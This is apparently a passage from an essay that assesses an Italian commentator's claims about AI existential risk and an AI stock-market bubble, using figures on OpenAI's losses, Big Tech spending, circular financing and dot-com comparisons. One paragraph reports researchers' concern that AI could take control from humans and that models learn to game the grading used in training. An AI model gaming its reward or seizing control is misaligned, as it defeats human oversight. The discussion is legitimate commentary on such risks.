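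The comparison with millenarianism applies to promises of paradise as well as warnings of doom. Together with the thesis of *Simulacri digitali*, it suggests that both might serve the industry. There is some basis for this suspicion. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and strict licensing might keep out smaller competitors.

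But Andreessen had as much money at stake as anyone, and he treated the same warnings as an enemy's propaganda. If they were simply good for business, he should have welcomed them. Gradual development doesn't guarantee safety either. Physicists also developed nuclear weapons gradually, in one laboratory after another, and the bombs still destroyed two cities. In 2017, Signorelli took the danger seriously enough to include existential risk in *Rivoluzione artificiale*.

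People outside the companies give these warnings too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and has continued to warn that AI could take control from humans. Both men know the technology well and have less reason than a chief executive to advertise it.

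Christiano's worry rests on a mechanism that researchers can study, although a historian of millenarianism might be unimpressed, since preachers have predicted the end of the world many times. Training rewards a model for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can measure how often today's models do this and test whether a different training method makes them do it less.

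## Was he right to call AI a bubble?

Signorelli's article "The artificial intelligence bubble is about to burst" appeared in October 2025. Guerre di Rete used the same words as the headline of its monthly newsletter, but added a question mark. According to the summary above the article, start-ups were burning money without making any, and investments worth trillions were not paying off. Signorelli wrote that the immense sums spent on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had so far produced no economic results worth noting. He feared a colossal disappointment, and added in brackets that the hype was "not only financial".

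People who call AI a bubble can mean that AI companies lose money, that investors pay too much for them, or that the technology does less than its promoters promised. Any of these can be true without the others. Amazon, for example, lost money for years and still made its early shareholders rich. Signorelli presents the losses as a fact. His use of "bubble" implies that investors are overpaying, and his use of "about to" implies a rough date. He says only that the technology might disappoint. He does not seem to have repeated or revised the forecast in a later article.

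Many people in finance shared his doubts. RTÉ's *Bubble Trouble* reported that Michael Burry, an investor famous for foreseeing the American mortgage crisis, had bet $1.1 billion that shares in Nvidia and Palantir would fall. In November, Nolan (2025) gave the opposing view in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*.

### Do AI companies lose money?

OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 on sales of $13 billion, or $1.69 for every dollar of sales, according to documents described by Fortune (2025). Sales were close to the forecast, but the net loss was $38.53 billion, more than four times what the company had expected. Clark (2026), in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics*, points out that accounting charges from the restructuring inflated that loss, so the $22 billion is a better guide to the cost of running the business.

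OpenAI has grown very quickly since then. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile for investors, puts the company's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.7 billion in the second, and an annualised $40 billion in July. An annualised figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would make July's revenue about $3.3 billion. The monthly average in the second quarter was $2.2 billion, so either sales jumped that summer or the two figures are based on different definitions of revenue.

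OpenAI's costs have so far grown almost as fast as its revenue. AI-Radar's *OpenAI's Operating Costs*, which relies on reporting by The Information, gives a cash burn of $3.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. If that figure is spending minus revenue, OpenAI was spending about $1.65 per dollar of revenue, almost the same as in 2025, although its revenue had tripled in a year. OpenAI has to pay for computing each time somebody asks ChatGPT a question, whereas an ordinary software company can serve an extra customer for almost nothing. In September 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* cited an estimate that over 90 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

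In late 2025 Anthropic forecast that its cash burn would fall to about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027, and that it would break even in 2028. OpenAI expected its operating losses in 2028 to equal about three-quarters of its revenue. Forecasts for investors deserve some suspicion, but these suggest that Signorelli was too sweeping when he doubted the business model of ChatGPT and all its competitors.

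The companies that supply the start-ups are very profitable. Nvidia made $58.3 billion in one quarter on revenue of $81.6 billion, according to Acta Verum's *What Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic's numbers actually say* (2026). Some of that profit comes from money the start-ups are losing. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal calculation that OpenAI's loss in one quarter equalled 65 percent of the rise in underlying earnings at Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the Journal said nobody could work out how much cash had passed from OpenAI to the others.

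In the long run the money has to come from customers who find AI worth paying for. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from 39 percent in its 2025 survey. That percentage would stay the same if a company already reporting gains had doubled them. Still, it did not rise in a year of such heavy spending, which supports Signorelli's remark about economic results, at least for most business customers.

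### Are investors paying too much?

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, about 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025.

If what the four companies buy lasts five years on average, they would need to earn $148 billion a year to recover the money they spent in 2026, before paying for electricity or staff. The five-year figure is rough, since chips may become obsolete sooner and buildings last much longer. OpenAI's annualised revenue in July was little more than a quarter of that $148 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the four, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and their data centres also serve customers unconnected with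 AI. But they will spend heavily again in 2027, and will need a return on that money too.

Some Big Tech companies can no longer pay for the AI build-out entirely out of their own income. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. The shortfall has to come from savings, shareholders or lenders. In *IA*, a study for the Italian bank Banca del Fucino, Giacché and Tonoletti (2026) cite figures showing that the five largest cloud and data-centre companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. Goldman Sachs expected $250 billion in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. Insurance against some of these companies defaulting has also become more expensive.

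Giacché and Tonoletti also describe the circular deals now common in the industry. OpenAI buys computing from Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy chips from Nvidia, which in turn invests in its customers or guarantees their debts. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Such a deal can benefit both sides, since Nvidia sells more chips and OpenAI borrows more cheaply. But it also makes demand look stronger than it is, because part of the money behind Nvidia's sales comes from Nvidia. Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, compares this with Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent customers the money to buy its products in the late 1990s. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the loans. Signorelli's phrase about opaque financial manoeuvres looks more justified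 now than it did in October 2025.

His timing looks worse. In the month the article appeared, Microsoft's stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI raised $110 billion the following February, which Prima Pagina News (2026) took as confirmation of the race to invest. Sacra now lists the company at $1.25 trillion. Nvidia's shares kept rising until 14 May 2026, when they reached $236.54. By the end of July they had fallen to about $200, close to their price when Signorelli gave his warning.

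Something like a burst did happen in South Korea, where the main stock index lost about 40 percent of its value in the summer of 2026. The market there depends heavily on the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. American investors had a smaller scare on 14 October, when CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 20 percent in a day. Lubello (2026), in *I primi scricchiolii dell’intelligenza artificiale*, thought such falls might be the first signs of worse trouble or might soon be forgotten. In late November, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’incognita della bolla e lo scontro tra Usa e Cina* (2026) still treated the bubble as an open question.

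The bubble had not burst thirteen months after Signorelli said it was about to. This doesn't prove him wrong about prices, because overpriced shares can keep rising. In August 2026, Sky TG24's *Intelligenza artificiale, Bce* reported on an analysis published on the European Central Bank's blog. The bank's economists found share valuations at levels not seen since the dot-com years and thought a correction was likely. But Signorelli set no deadline, so his forecast can't be proved wrong, and readers who sold their shares because of the headline would have missed seven more months of rising prices at Nvidia.

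### Does the technology do less than promised?

Signorelli's fear of a colossal disappointment has held up badly on the models' abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this figure was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software.

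An even more striking example comes from mathematics, where in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit and says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Either way, the program is far more capable than the spam filter in Signorelli's first book.

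A famous proof earns very little, however. At its 2025 rate of spending, OpenAI would spend the million-dollar prize in about 24 minutes. METR's measure has a similar limit for businesses, because it is based on a model succeeding only half the time, so somebody has to check each result. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the company saves little. This may be one reason McKinsey's figure did not rise while the models improved so much. Another may be that firms need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, as factories did with electric motors.

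Investors may not have that long. In December 2025, Banca del Fucino (2025) was certain that AI would change work to some extent, but much less sure that it would do so soon enough to justify the share prices. Bonds also have to be repaid on fixed dates, even if customers have not yet worked out how to use the product.

### The dot-com crash

Investors were in a similar position in the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies borrowed huge sums to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow rapidly. They were broadly right, as traffic roughly doubled every year, but many companies built at the same time and some had counted on even faster growth. Most of the new fibre lay unused and the price of carrying data collapsed, but the companies still owed the same debts. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. By then,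 the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

The internet did most of what its promoters had promised, but the people who used the cables benefited much more than those who had paid for them. When several firms can supply the same thing, competition usually pushes the price towards the cost of providing it, and customers keep most of the gain. Giacché and Tonoletti expect the same to happen with AI, with cheap models becoming a normal starting point for every business. They note that Chinese models recently accounted for more than half of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Those models had a negligible share there in January 2025, though OpenRouter is only one channel in the market.

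Even investors who picked a good company could lose money. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, was profitable for most of the next quarter-century, yet its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025. *OpenAI*, an issue of the Italian newsletter Techtalking, explains that investors in a panic sell everything associated with the bubble, including sound companies such as Amazon and Microsoft in 2000.

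The AI boom looks safer than the dot-com boom in some ways and riskier in others. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from older businesses, which most dot-com companies never had. But fibre-optic cable can stay useful for decades, so a firm that bought it cheaply in 2002 could wait for demand to catch up, while an AI chip that sits idle for five years may be worth very little. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Che cosa succede se scoppia la bolla dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) predicted that a burst would do more damage than the dot-com crash, in both the European Union and the United States. Much of the extra damage would come from debt. According to New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?*, a fall in share prices mostly destroys paper wealth, whereas a credit bubble can set off a chain of defaults when it bursts.

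### Who would gain from a crash?

Amazon's history suggests that a crash would not weaken the largest companies, though critics of Big Tech might hope it would. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com peak, but it stayed in business because it had sold almost $700 million of bonds in February 2000, weeks before the market turned. The online retailers eToys and Webvan ran out of money in 2001, which left Amazon with fewer rivals.

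In an AI crash, OpenAI and CoreWeave would be more vulnerable than Google and Microsoft because they depend on continued outside funding. Google could rely on its advertising income and Microsoft on its income from office software. Both would lose money on their data centres, and Microsoft would also lose money on its stake in OpenAI, but they could buy failing competitors' equipment at a discount and hire their engineers. This would further concentrate data and computing in the companies that already hold most of both.

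A crash would benefit some smaller users too. Linkiesta's *Cosa resterà dopo lo sgonfiamento della bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* predicts that data centres and servers would become cheaper, although the most advanced models would not come up for sale. A university that can't afford Nvidia's chips today might then be able to rent them and run an open-weight model.

The effects of the crash would depend largely on its cause. If lenders become too nervous to keep lending, the companies with the most cash will probably survive and take over customers from the ones that fail. If cheap Chinese models cause it by driving down prices, the survivors will take over a less profitable market. American officials have raised concerns about the security of those models, and Giacché and Tonoletti point out that restricting them on those grounds would also protect the American companies' market power.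 They think the American companies could eventually lose their technical lead under such protection, because they would have less reason to innovate.
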